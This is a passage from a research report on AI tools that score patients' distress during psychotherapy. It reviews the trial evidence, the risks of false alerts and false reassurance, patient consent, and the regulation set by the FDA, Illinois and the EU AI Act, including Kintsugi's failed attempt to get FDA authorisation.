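| Anxiety, with Eleos | 8.30 | 6.60 | 5.88 |
| Anxiety, usual care | 7.63 | 5.89 | 7.00 |

Depression fell by 34% with Eleos and 20% without, but the difference between the groups' changes over time was not statistically significant for depression or anxiety. The article still concludes that therapy with the platform was more effective. Its "large effect sizes" describe change within the Eleos group, which includes any improvement that would have happened anyway. After one month, depression had improved more in the usual-care group, though that figure may be a copying error, since its average and standard deviation are identical to those for anxiety.

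Therapists could also choose which group to join, so those who used Eleos may have been more enthusiastic or better organised. Their patients attended 5.2 sessions on average, compared with 3.1 in usual care, and the extra therapy could explain some of the improvement. Some of the researchers worked for Eleos Health.

*The feasibility and acceptability of automated feedback and deliberate practice* (Malins, Figueredo and Saxon, 2026) studied nine therapists in England's National Health Service. Software predicted from session recordings whether patients were likely to improve, and the therapists used the predictions in 32 hours of skills training. Their skills improved sharply. Anxiety reliably improved in 65% of patients seen in the ten weeks before the training and 75% of those seen during it. For depression, the figures were 58% and 61%. Neither difference was significant, and there was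 no comparison group. Relatively few patients agreed to automated analysis, so most of the gains may have come from the training itself rather than the predictions.

Improving therapists' skills doesn't guarantee better outcomes for patients. *Relationships Among Patients' Interpersonal Behaviors in Sessions, Therapist Competence* describes a German randomised trial in which trainees treating depression received ratings and suggestions from human experts. The feedback made the trainees more competent, but it did not reduce their patients' depression more than treatment without it, or improve the relationship between patient and therapist.

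da Silva, Ferreira and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Supervision and Training of Psychologists*, found 73 sources on AI in therapists' training and supervision. In the clearest experiment, 151 people who were not therapists practised with a simulated client. Those who received automated feedback used 91% more reflections, in which a counsellor restates what the client has said, and still used 76% more after the feedback stopped. Software also counted the reflections, and no real client was involved. For a university clinic where patients improved under AI-supported supervision, da Silva and colleagues point out that the study could not separate the effect of the AI from that of the treatment and the human supervisors.

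A much larger trial, Project AFFECT, may soon provide more evidence. Its protocol, *Enhancing the quality of cognitive behavioral therapy in community mental health*, describes a test of software that scores therapists' CBT skills. The software comes from Lyssn, whose co-founders include several researchers from the Flemotomos paper. Five clinics start with their usual services and switch to the software one after another, in random order. Veeva's *AI Based Fidelity Feedback to Enhance CBT*, a copy of the registry entry, lists an expected minimum of 1,875 patients and 50 therapists. The trial finished on 31 January 2026, according to Syfrah, another site that copies registry entries, but the search found no trial results. The trial also uses the AI scores to measure therapists' skills, so therapists could improve their scores by learning what the software rewards. The patients' depression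 and anxiety questionnaires provide a separate check.

### How a wrong score could do harm

A low score can be falsely reassuring. Suppose a therapist thinks there is a 30% chance that the patient who said "I'm fine" is highly distressed. Her software detects 80% of distressed turns, wrongly flags 10% of the others, and gives no alert. The chance that the patient is distressed should then fall to

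$$\frac{0.30 \times 0.20}{0.30 \times 0.20 + 0.70 \times 0.90} \approx 0.09.$$

But the 80% detection rate is an average. If the software detects only 40% of distress in people who speak quietly and without expression, the chance that such a patient is distressed when there is no alert is still 22%. The missing alert would reassure the therapist too much, and she might not ask the question she would have asked without the software.

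None of the studies in this report measured how much therapists defer to a distress estimate, but people defer to software in other parts of medicine. In an experiment reported in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 82% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 80% to 20%. A therapist has an advantage over a radiologist because she can ask the patient, but this helps only if she is willing to trust the answer over the estimate.

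Even researchers can be quick to believe the software over the patient. Khaikin, Tiruvadi and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning–Based Audiovisual Phenotyping for Measuring Communication, Shared Decision-Making, and Trust*, interviewed 24 patients with depression about how their doctors communicated with them and could analyse only six of the recordings. Four of the six patients rated their experience as good, but for three of those four, the software found negative or neutral emotions in a clip where the patient described something positive.

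Khaikin and colleagues suggest that such patients may report good experiences out of politeness or because doctors have power over them. The software may also have been wrong, and the study could not distinguish between these explanations. In one clip, the top results from the patient's face were pain, sadness and distress, while those from his voice were determination, excitement and amusement. The team included researchers from Hume AI, which made the software.

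A therapist who made the same assumption might tell a patient that she is more upset than she admits. If the software is wrong, the patient has to defend her own account of how she feels. *Differing perspectives on artificial intelligence in mental healthcare among patients* surveyed 500 adults. Several vulnerable groups said they would blame or lose trust in those involved, including mental health professionals, if AI led to harm or conflicting assessments.

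False alerts can also divert the conversation from what the patient was about to say. Suppose a patient falls silent before saying something difficult about her sister. An alert appears, and the therapist says, "You seem upset." The patient explains that she has a cold, and the conversation moves on to her health. After enough false alerts, the therapist will probably stop looking at the screen. Doctors who prescribe by computer have had this problem for years. In a research review, *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2006), van der Sijs and colleagues found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of the alerts.

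### When distress is part of the treatment

In exposure therapy, distress often has to rise for the treatment to work. A man who is afraid of dogs might predict a 90% chance that a dog will bite him if he stays in a room with it. After 20 minutes without a bite, he puts the chance at 20%, but his distress rating (SUDS) is still 70 out of 100, so the exercise would look like a failure on a chart of distress.

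Many therapists would call it a success. On the older view of exposure, fear should fall during the exercise as the patient gets used to the situation, so some therapists wait for the SUDS rating to halve. The psychologist Michelle Craske and her colleagues argue that patients benefit mainly from learning that what they feared does not happen, and they cite evidence that a fall in fear during a session does not reliably predict lasting improvement. If they are right, the change from 90% to 20% is a better sign of progress than the score of 70, and a distress estimate would not detect that change.

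In exposure therapy for a fear of dogs, a therapist who tried to lower a patient's distress score could weaken the treatment. She might reassure him that the dog is friendly or end the exercise early, and he could conclude that he was safe only because she stepped in. A low score can also be a bad sign, because he may be avoiding thoughts of the dog by staring at the wall and counting backwards. The software might then detect his calm voice correctly and still mislead the therapist about whether the exercise was working.

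Distress can be useful in other treatments too, such as when a bereaved patient cries for the first time in months. In the recordings of patients with depression, sessions with more emotional variability were associated with better outcomes. But severe distress can also mean that the patient is panicking, or that the therapist has hurt or misunderstood her.

The therapist and patient could decide in advance how to interpret the scores. *Stakeholder Perspectives on Humanistic Implementation of Computer Perception in Healthcare* (Kostick-Quenet, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "personalized roadmap" for software that monitors patients' behaviour or emotions. The roadmap sets out what the software will measure, who sees the results and when, which values require action, and what to do if the patient disagrees with the software. For the man with the dog, the plan might be to ignore high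 scores during exposure and ask about avoidance if the scores are unexpectedly low.

### Being recorded and being analysed

Many patients say they don't mind a recorder. In *Enhanced psychosocial assessment and rapid follow-up care*, a study of people who went to emergency departments after self-harm or with suicidal thoughts, all the patients interviewed were indifferent to it, and several forgot it was there. The practitioners were more anxious because they worried about their performance. In *Comparing the Feasibility and Acceptability of a Virtual Human, Teletherapy*, a study of stress management for women, 26 participants did not mind the recorder, three forgot about it and four felt slightly self-conscious. Both studies included only people who had agreed to take part, so those most opposed to recording had probably already declined.

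Other patients have good reasons to be wary. *A randomised controlled feasibility study of interpersonal art psychotherapy* reports that some patients in a secure hospital associated audio recorders with police interviews. A counsellor quoted in *Improving the quality of counseling and clinical supervision in opioid treatment programs* said, "My population is not very trusting of systems."

Patients accept being recorded more readily than having a company's AI analyse the recording. In *Informed Consent for Ambient Documentation Using Generative AI in Ambulatory Care*, Lawrence, Kuram and colleagues (2025) surveyed 103 patients in New York who had experience of software that listens to medical appointments and drafts the doctor's notes. After a brief description of the software, 82% consented to its use, but only 55% did when the description also covered its AI features, data storage and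 the companies involved. About 63% were comfortable with AI for routine notes but only 30% with AI for diagnosis, and a distress estimate is arguably closer to a diagnosis than to a note.

In the same survey, 35% of patients said they would be more likely to censor themselves about mental health if the software was listening. These patients were predicting their own behaviour, but there are examples of people changing what they say when recorded. *Video recording as a data collection method in vulnerable populations* describes a couple who began to talk quietly when the doctor left the room. The wife then looked at the camera and signalled to her husband to be quiet. If a patient holds back in therapy, the distress estimate becomes less accurate and the therapist learns less than she would have without the software.

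Using such scores secretly would be worse than using them openly. Psychiatric News' *For Psychotherapy Patients, No AI Is Better Than Any AI* reports on a survey in which adults judged therapy less acceptable when the therapist used AI to help with communication. They found therapy least acceptable, and were least willing to continue it, when the therapist hid the AI use. The survey did not cover emotion analysis, and the participants came from the general public rather than from people seeking therapy.

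Attitudes to AI depend a lot on who makes the final judgement. Participants in *Perspectives of Individuals With Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder on the Role of Artificial Intelligence* generally accepted AI as a support, provided that clinicians interpreted the results. *Clinicians’ Attitudes and Perceptions on the Adoption of AI*, a 2026 review, describes counsellors and psychotherapists as curious and optimistic about AI as an addition to therapy, but worried about human connection, privacy and bias. Kostick-Quenet and colleagues interviewed 102 patients, caregivers, clinicians, developers and scholars, and a recurring point was that a reading means little without its context and the patient's own account. The patients were aged 12 to 17, and adult patients may have different views.

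Whatever the law requires, a patient can't give meaningful consent without knowing who will hear the recording, how long they will keep it and whether a company will use it to improve its product. Lawrence and colleagues found that 59% of patients did not want the vendor to have their data, and many of the doctors didn't know where the data went. The patient also needs to know that the software analyses how she sounds as well as what she says. In the text-message trial, patients could withhold any message from the researchers. A patient in a session can avoid a topic but has much less control over her tone of voice.

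If the patients who trust their therapists least refuse to take part, a trial will mostly test the software on people who are comfortable with it. A clinic should therefore report how many patients refused. It should also make sure that refusing doesn't affect their care.

### A live alert or a review after the session

Whether to show an alert depends on how often it is right and on what each kind of error costs. Let *p* be the share of alerts that are correct and *q* the share of those that tell the therapist something she had missed. If a useful alert brings a benefit *B* and a false one has a cost *C*, the alerts do more good than harm when

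$$p\,q\,B > (1 - p)\,C.$$

Suppose 30% of alerts are correct, as in the earlier example where 5% of turns showed high distress, and the therapist had already noticed the distress in half of those cases. The benefit of a useful alert would have to be at least 0.70 / (0.30 × 0.5), or about 4.7 times the harm of a false one. The formula favors the software because it ignores false reassurance and assumes that a correct but unnecessary alert does no harm.

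Reviewing the alerts after the session makes *C* much smaller, but it can also reduce *B*.

| What happens | Live alert | Review after the session |
|---|---|---|
| The software flags a calm moment | The therapist may interrupt the patient or change the subject | The therapist loses perhaps half a minute listening to the clip |
| The software misses distress | The therapist may feel reassured and move on | The moment is still in the recording, but she may listen only to the flagged clips |
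| The software finds distress she missed | She can respond at once | She has to wait until the next session |

The case for showing scores during a session is strongest when waiting is dangerous, for example if a patient is thinking of suicide. But missing a patient at risk would also do the most harm in that situation, so the therapist would still have to ask about suicide directly, whatever the score. For most other purposes, a week's delay probably matters less than interrupting the session.

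People who have tried feedback both during and after a conversation disagree about which is better. *It Wouldn't Have Been So Apparent to Me* (2026) studied software that highlights progress in a person's thinking during a conversation. About half of the participants preferred feedback during the conversation, while they still remembered the context, and half preferred it afterwards, when it helped them connect scattered moments. One said that having to open every highlight "takes away from keeping the conversation flow". Another wanted simple highlights during the conversation and the details later.

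Flemotomos and colleagues cite research from 1988 that found immediate feedback more effective than delayed feedback. Their system produces its report only after the session, but it could do so within the hour, so quick feedback doesn't have to interrupt the patient.

A therapist could also go through the chart with the patient at the start of the next session. The patient might say that one peak came from a joke and that a quiet stretch was the worst part of the hour. Her memory may not be exact, and the chart could influence what she remembers, so it would be better to ask her to rate a few moments before she sees it.

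## What do regulators allow, and what has happened to products?

In the United States, software that scores a patient's distress probably counts as a medical device if its maker sells it for assessing or monitoring people with a psychiatric condition. A company can often avoid regulation by selling similar software for managing stress. Kintsugi, which made a voice-based screening tool for depression, spent years seeking authorisation and shut down in February 2026 without receiving it. Illinois forbids therapists to let AI detect emotions, while the European Union allows AI emotion detection in health care under certain conditions.

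### When a distress estimate is a medical device

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States, including software. The law defines a device as a product "intended for use in the diagnosis of disease or other conditions", or in treating or preventing them, according to the FDA's *Executive Summary for the Digital Health Advisory Committee Meeting* (2025), the background paper for a November 2025 meeting of its outside advisers. The FDA judges intent from the maker's claims, the product's design and how the maker sells it. Two companies could therefore sell the same algorithm, one as a medical device and the other not.

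The FDA's category of mental health diagnostics covers anything meant to contribute to assessing, monitoring or diagnosing a patient, so a distress estimate can qualify without naming a disorder. Gupta (2025), in *FDA Perspective*, gave the committee two examples that resemble a distress estimate, the computer tests TOVA and QbCheck. Both measure traits such as attention and impulse control to help clinicians assess attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), but neither determines whether a patient has it. None of the authorised devices in Gupta's examples scores a patient's voice.

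The FDA doesn't enforce its rules for every product that meets the definition of a medical device. Guerrieri (2025), in *FDA Perspective*, described an app that offers people with diagnosed anxiety a coping "skill of the day". The FDA doesn't enforce its rules for such apps because the risk is low, but it does regulate software that delivers behavioural therapy for psychiatric disorders. It would be hard to argue that a distress estimate belongs in the same category as the coping app, because a wrong score could change a patient's treatment.

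Companies have two other ways to stay outside the rules, and the FDA revised its guidance on both in January 2026. The first is to sell a wellness product. FDA's *General Wellness* (2026) covers low-risk products that promote a healthy lifestyle, and Northeastern University's *New Published FDA Guidance* (2026) lists claims to "promote relaxation or manage stress" among the examples. An app that tells healthy people how stressed they sound might qualify. It would be harder to defend as a wellness product if the company told therapists that it detects worsening depression.

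The other way to avoid regulation as a device is an exemption for software that supports clinicians' decisions. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026), the FDA is more likely to treat such software as a device if clinicians can't see how it works. An arousal rating based on three visible measurements would be easier for them to understand than one based on 768 numbers from a speech network. JD Supra's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator* warns that time-critical use can also bring software under FDA oversight. This is a bigger problem for a live cue that the therapist is meant to respond to within seconds than for a chart that she reads after the session. The exemption also doesn't cover software that analyses certain kinds of signal, and the FDA could decide that a voice recording is one of them.

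### What the De Novo route asks for

High-risk devices need premarket approval, which requires the maker to show that the device is safe and effective in its own right. The maker of a low- or moderate-risk device can use a simpler route, called 510(k), if it shows that the device is as safe and effective as one already on the market. The De Novo route is for low- and moderate-risk devices with no such equivalent. The maker of a device that estimates distress from speech would probably have to use De Novo, and makers of later products could then use that device as their comparison under 510(k).

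Under De Novo, the FDA can set conditions for the new type of device. Gupta's examples include software validation, clinical testing before sale, a risk management plan and a plan for checking performance after sale. He also explained that the evidence needed depends on what the device does. He didn't discuss distress estimates, but his categories apply to them fairly easily.

| Use | What Gupta described for the closest function | What it would mean for a distress estimate |
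|---|---|---|
| Live cue | Accuracy, precision and stable results when the measurement is repeated | Agreement with a good rating of the same moment |
| Session review, including charts over several weeks | Data over time showing that the device detects clinically meaningful changes | Repeated sessions with the same patients, some of whom get better or worse |
| Screening | How the device fits with existing assessments and how clinicians will interpret it | Comparison with a proper diagnostic assessment |

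Developers also have to define what Gupta called "clinical truth", the FDA's version of the reference label. A diagnostic interview can provide this for depression. Nobody has an equivalent for distress in a single speaking turn, so a company with a live cue would have to persuade the FDA to accept patients' ratings, listeners' ratings or a combination.

The advisers spent most of the November meeting discussing a prescription chatbot that treats depression, according to FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025). They mentioned voice analysis only as something such a chatbot might add. Some of their concerns still apply to distress estimates. They wanted trials to measure how often a device misses a safety problem, and to assess how well patients function as well as their PHQ-9 scores, according to FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief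 Summary* (2025).

Brooke Trainum, an invited speaker, told the committee that people often ignore frequent alerts. The psychologist Vaile Wright said that software that writes clinicians' notes may begin to help with diagnosis. A clinic could therefore start receiving distress estimates through an update to that software, without deciding to buy them.

### Kintsugi's attempt

Kintsugi had four formal consultations with the FDA about its plans, one a year from 2022 to 2025. Its founder, Grace Chang, told the advisory committee that the early meetings covered the choice of reference standard and the design of the main study (Chang, in *Voice Biomarker AI in Mental Health*). The 2024 meeting covered the minimum accuracy, and the 2025 meeting covered whether the tool would be useful in a clinic. Each meeting lasted an hour, and Chang complained that a cycle of feedback could take 100 days or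 more.

The company first piloted Kintsugi's software with 132 people in California. A psychiatrist interviewed each of them using the Structured Clinical Interview for DSM-5 (SCID), which covers the criteria for each disorder. The main study would have compared the software with the same interview in up to 1,000 English-speaking adults across the United States. That is a stronger test than the company's published study, which used only a questionnaire. The plan excluded heavy smokers and people with voice disorders, strokes or neurological diseases, so the result wouldn't have shown how the tool performs with many of the patients it is most likely to misclassify.

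Kintsugi began recruiting for its study in March 2025 and expected to finish that October. A 2026 copy of the registry entry still listed the study as enrolling.

The study had a single group, without randomisation. Zuckerman, in *Testimony of Dr. Diana Zuckerman at the FDA Advisory Committee*, objected to such designs for mental health devices because depression comes and goes even without treatment. Her objection is strong against trials of therapy software but weaker here, because a study of diagnostic accuracy compares the software and the clinician on the same people.

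### How accurate could a perfect tool look?

Chang told the committee that the interview itself is a shaky standard, with a kappa of only 0.28. Even a perfect model, she argued, would appear to have a sensitivity and specificity of about 75%. The arithmetic works under simple assumptions. Suppose half of the participants are depressed, so that two interviewers would agree on 50% of them by chance. A kappa of 0.28 then means that they agree on 64%. If each interviewer is right with probability *a*, and their mistakes are independent and equally common in both directions, then

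$$a^2 + (1-a)^2 = 0.64, \qquad a \approx 0.76.$$

A tool that was always right would therefore agree with a single interviewer about 76% of the time.

The weak point in Chang's argument is the assumed agreement of 0.28 between interviewers. The 2013 field trials of the psychiatric manual DSM-5 found the same figure when pairs of clinicians separately assessed patients for major depression without a structured interview. Interviewers who use the SCID, which is a structured interview, should agree more often. If a SCID interview is right 90% of the time, a tool that agrees with it on 75% of people is right only about 81% of the time. On Chang's assumption, the same tool would be right about 97% of the time. To show which estimate was closer, Kintsugi would have had to measure how well its own interviewers agreed.

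Chang also argued that the tool would be valuable even if it gave no result for 35% of people. Doctors screen for depression in fewer than 4% of primary care visits, so a result for the other 65% would increase screening about 15-fold. But this figure includes people who get a wrong result, and it assumes that clinics would use the tool at every visit.

### Did the company ever file?

Accounts of how far Kintsugi got with the FDA are inconsistent. Chang's slides refer to a study "in its FDA De Novo submission", which suggests the company had already applied. But in her talk she called the study "upcoming", according to the FDA's transcript, and the approved minutes also describe the De Novo submission as upcoming. The company announced its closure on 11 February 2026, according to AI Directory. In her farewell letter, Chang wrote that Kintsugi had "navigated the rigorous path of FDA De Novo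 Clearance", which could suggest that it had succeeded, but she also wrote that it might not have reached the finish line.

Hart (2026), in *It's not easy to get depression-detecting AI through the FDA*, reported that Kintsugi ran out of money "waiting for its final submission". Innolitics' *How to Get Your Gen AI Device to Market* (2026) states outright that Kintsugi never filed and had spent $16 million on regulatory work. Innolitics sells regulatory advice and acknowledges that it has no inside knowledge of what happened.

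Kintsugi most likely never filed a De Novo request with the FDA. The minutes and the transcript are the best evidence, because they are consistent and date from three months before the closure. Kintsugi could still have filed at the last minute, since the FDA doesn't publish pending or declined requests. None of these accounts describes a refusal, so it would be wrong to cite Kintsugi as a case of the FDA rejecting voice analysis.

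The cause is harder to determine. Hart mentions government shutdowns, failed fundraising and rules designed for products that stay the same after approval. The FDA partly addresses the last problem. Guerrieri described a plan in which a company specifies future changes to its algorithm and how it will test them, so that it doesn't need a new application for each one.

### What the company claimed and what it released

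Some of Chang's claims went well beyond the published evidence. She told the committee about Dreavita, a therapy business that had tried the software in a few hundred patient visits. The owner reported a 19-fold return on investment, and Chang said that the number of patients leaving had fallen by about half. In one case, the software detected depression at the first visit of a veteran who had come about post-traumatic stress disorder. There was no comparison group, so nobody can tell how much of this was due to the software. The clinic had also begun telling new patients how many visits each therapist's patients typically needed before they felt better, and this alone might have persuaded some to stay.

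The Dreavita trial put a live cue into a therapy clinic. Chang said the software ran quietly during the conversation and sent the clinician a "gentle cue" that was "invisible to the patient". She didn't explain what the patients knew about the software.

After the closure, Kintsugi put its depression and anxiety model online for anyone to download. The model sorts speakers into three levels of depression and four of anxiety, which are based on questionnaire scores. In its notes for users, Kintsugi limits the model to recordings of a single person speaking English, although Chang had called the technology "language-agnostic". A therapist would therefore have to separate the speakers in a session recording before using it. Kintsugi also warns that the model may do worse with background noise or outside controlled conditions.

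The notes list "continuous monitoring" as an intended use. Kintsugi's published study recorded each person once, so it provides no evidence that the model can follow changes in a patient. The company promoted the software as analysing how people speak, not what they say. But Kintsugi built the model on the transcription software Whisper, so the model may well use some of the words too.

Downloading the model does not give a clinic FDA authorisation. Nicholas Cummins, a speech researcher at King's College London, told Hart that open releases often lack the training and testing records that regulators expect. Companies would more likely use the model as a starting point and add their own data. Others are already adapting it. *DAM TFLite Dynamic-Range Quantized Weights*, for example, provides a smaller version that can run on a phone or similar device.

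Hart also raised the concern that employers or insurers might use the model to look for signs of depression. Chang thought this unlikely, because the organisations with the most to gain from misuse would face the highest barriers to it. That may be true of large insurers, but a small employer with recorded calls would need little more than a programmer to use the model this way.

### Products already on sale

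Four months after Kintsugi closed, Canary Speech (2026) announced that its product Canary Ambient was available in Zoom's app marketplace. In the headline, the company promised "Real-Time Vocal Biomarker Insights" in every telehealth visit. Clinicians can install the software, but its availability in an app marketplace doesn't show that its readings are accurate or replace a clinical review.

A clinic considering such a product needs to know what the company has tested and on whom. The published studies of Ellipsis Health's and Kintsugi's software both used depression questionnaires as the reference label, and neither involved therapy sessions. A vendor could cite such studies accurately and still have no evidence that its product can identify a distressed moment in therapy.

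Authorisation doesn't guarantee a product's survival either. According to Innolitics, Pear Therapeutics had three FDA-authorised treatment apps but earned $12.7 million against expenses of $136 million, and filed for bankruptcy in 2023. Insurers wanted evidence that such products work in routine care, which companies could no longer afford to collect after paying for the trials the FDA required. Innolitics concludes that companies should be able to collect more of the evidence after launch. That would help companies with little money, but more patients would use tools whose benefits were still uncertain.

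*FDA seeks feedback on generative AI regulations* (Reuter, 2026) reported that the FDA published a discussion paper in August 2026 on the "unique risks" and potential of generative AI in patient care. Two weeks later, Yesil Science's *FDA bypasses authorization for generative AI devices* (2026) described the government as letting medical AI reach patients first and prove its safety later. Such an approach could matter more for distress estimates from audio language models, which are a form of generative AI, than for older software that only measures the voice. By late September, the FDA's list of AI-enabled devices had 1,614 entries, and none was a generative AI product for a mental health condition, according to *Is AI therapy FDA-approved?* (Moen, 2026).

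### Illinois forbids therapists to use it

A product can satisfy the FDA and still be illegal for a therapist to use. Illinois's Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, which took effect in August 2025, is known mainly for banning AI therapists, but it also restricts how human therapists use AI. Licensed professionals may not let AI make independent therapeutic decisions, talk to clients therapeutically, or "detect emotions or mental states". Each violation carries a fine of up to $10,000.

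That last ban clearly covers a live distress cue. It apparently also covers reviews after the session and software that scores transcripts, because the wording doesn't depend on when the therapist sees the result or whether the software analyses the voice. The Act lets therapists use AI to analyse anonymised data for trends, but a chart of one patient's distress is useful only if the therapist knows whose it is. A company might argue that a plain graph of pitch and loudness detects no emotion, but that would be harder to argue if the company labelled the graph "distress".

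The ban probably doesn't cover screening by a family doctor, because the Act's definition of a licensed professional leaves out physicians. The same software could therefore be legal for a family doctor to use but illegal for a psychologist, who would be better qualified to judge whether the score made sense.

Nevada's 2025 law instead bars mental health providers from using AI to deliver care directly but allows it for administrative work such as scheduling and records. A live cue would probably count as part of the care, but it is less clear whether a review that only a supervisor sees would.

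### The EU allows medical use, with conditions

Since 2 February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned software that infers emotions from biometric data, including the voice, in workplaces and educational institutions. The Act makes exceptions for medical and safety reasons. For a patient, an ordinary clinic is neither a workplace nor an educational institution, so the ban doesn't prevent a therapist from using a distress estimate there. A university counselling service would probably have to rely on the medical exception.

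Where the ban doesn't apply, emotion recognition counts as high-risk. Developers have to manage risks, check the quality of their training data, keep technical records, and design the software so that a person can oversee it and override its output. Clinics have to tell patients that the system is in use, so Chang's "invisible to the patient" cue could be lawful only if the patient knew the system was running. The same rules would apply to a live cue and to a review of the recording. Software that reads only a transcript may fall outside the emotion recognition category, because the European Commission's guidelines don't treat written text as biometric data.

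A screening tool for depression may not count as emotion recognition, since depression is a disorder and not an emotion. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, would still usually treat it as high-risk, because the Act puts AI in medical devices in that category if an outside body must assess them. European law generally requires such an assessment for software that informs diagnosis or treatment. Software sold to estimate distress in clinical use could be high-risk both as emotion recognition and as a medical device.

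Under the original Act, the high-risk duties were to start on 2 August 2026 for emotion recognition and on 2 August 2027 for AI in medical devices. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing these dates to no later than 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively. The original dates may have changed, so developers need to check the current text of the Act.

The workplace ban can also affect therapists. Software that separates the patient's voice from the therapist's could easily score both, and a clinic's managers might want to see which therapists sound tense or bored. That would be inferring employees' emotions at work, and treating the patient doesn't obviously qualify it for the ban's medical exception. Under the Commission's guidelines, that exception is narrow and doesn't cover general monitoring of workers' stress. An employer that searched recorded calls for stressed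 staff would probably break the ban, even if it offered them counselling afterwards.
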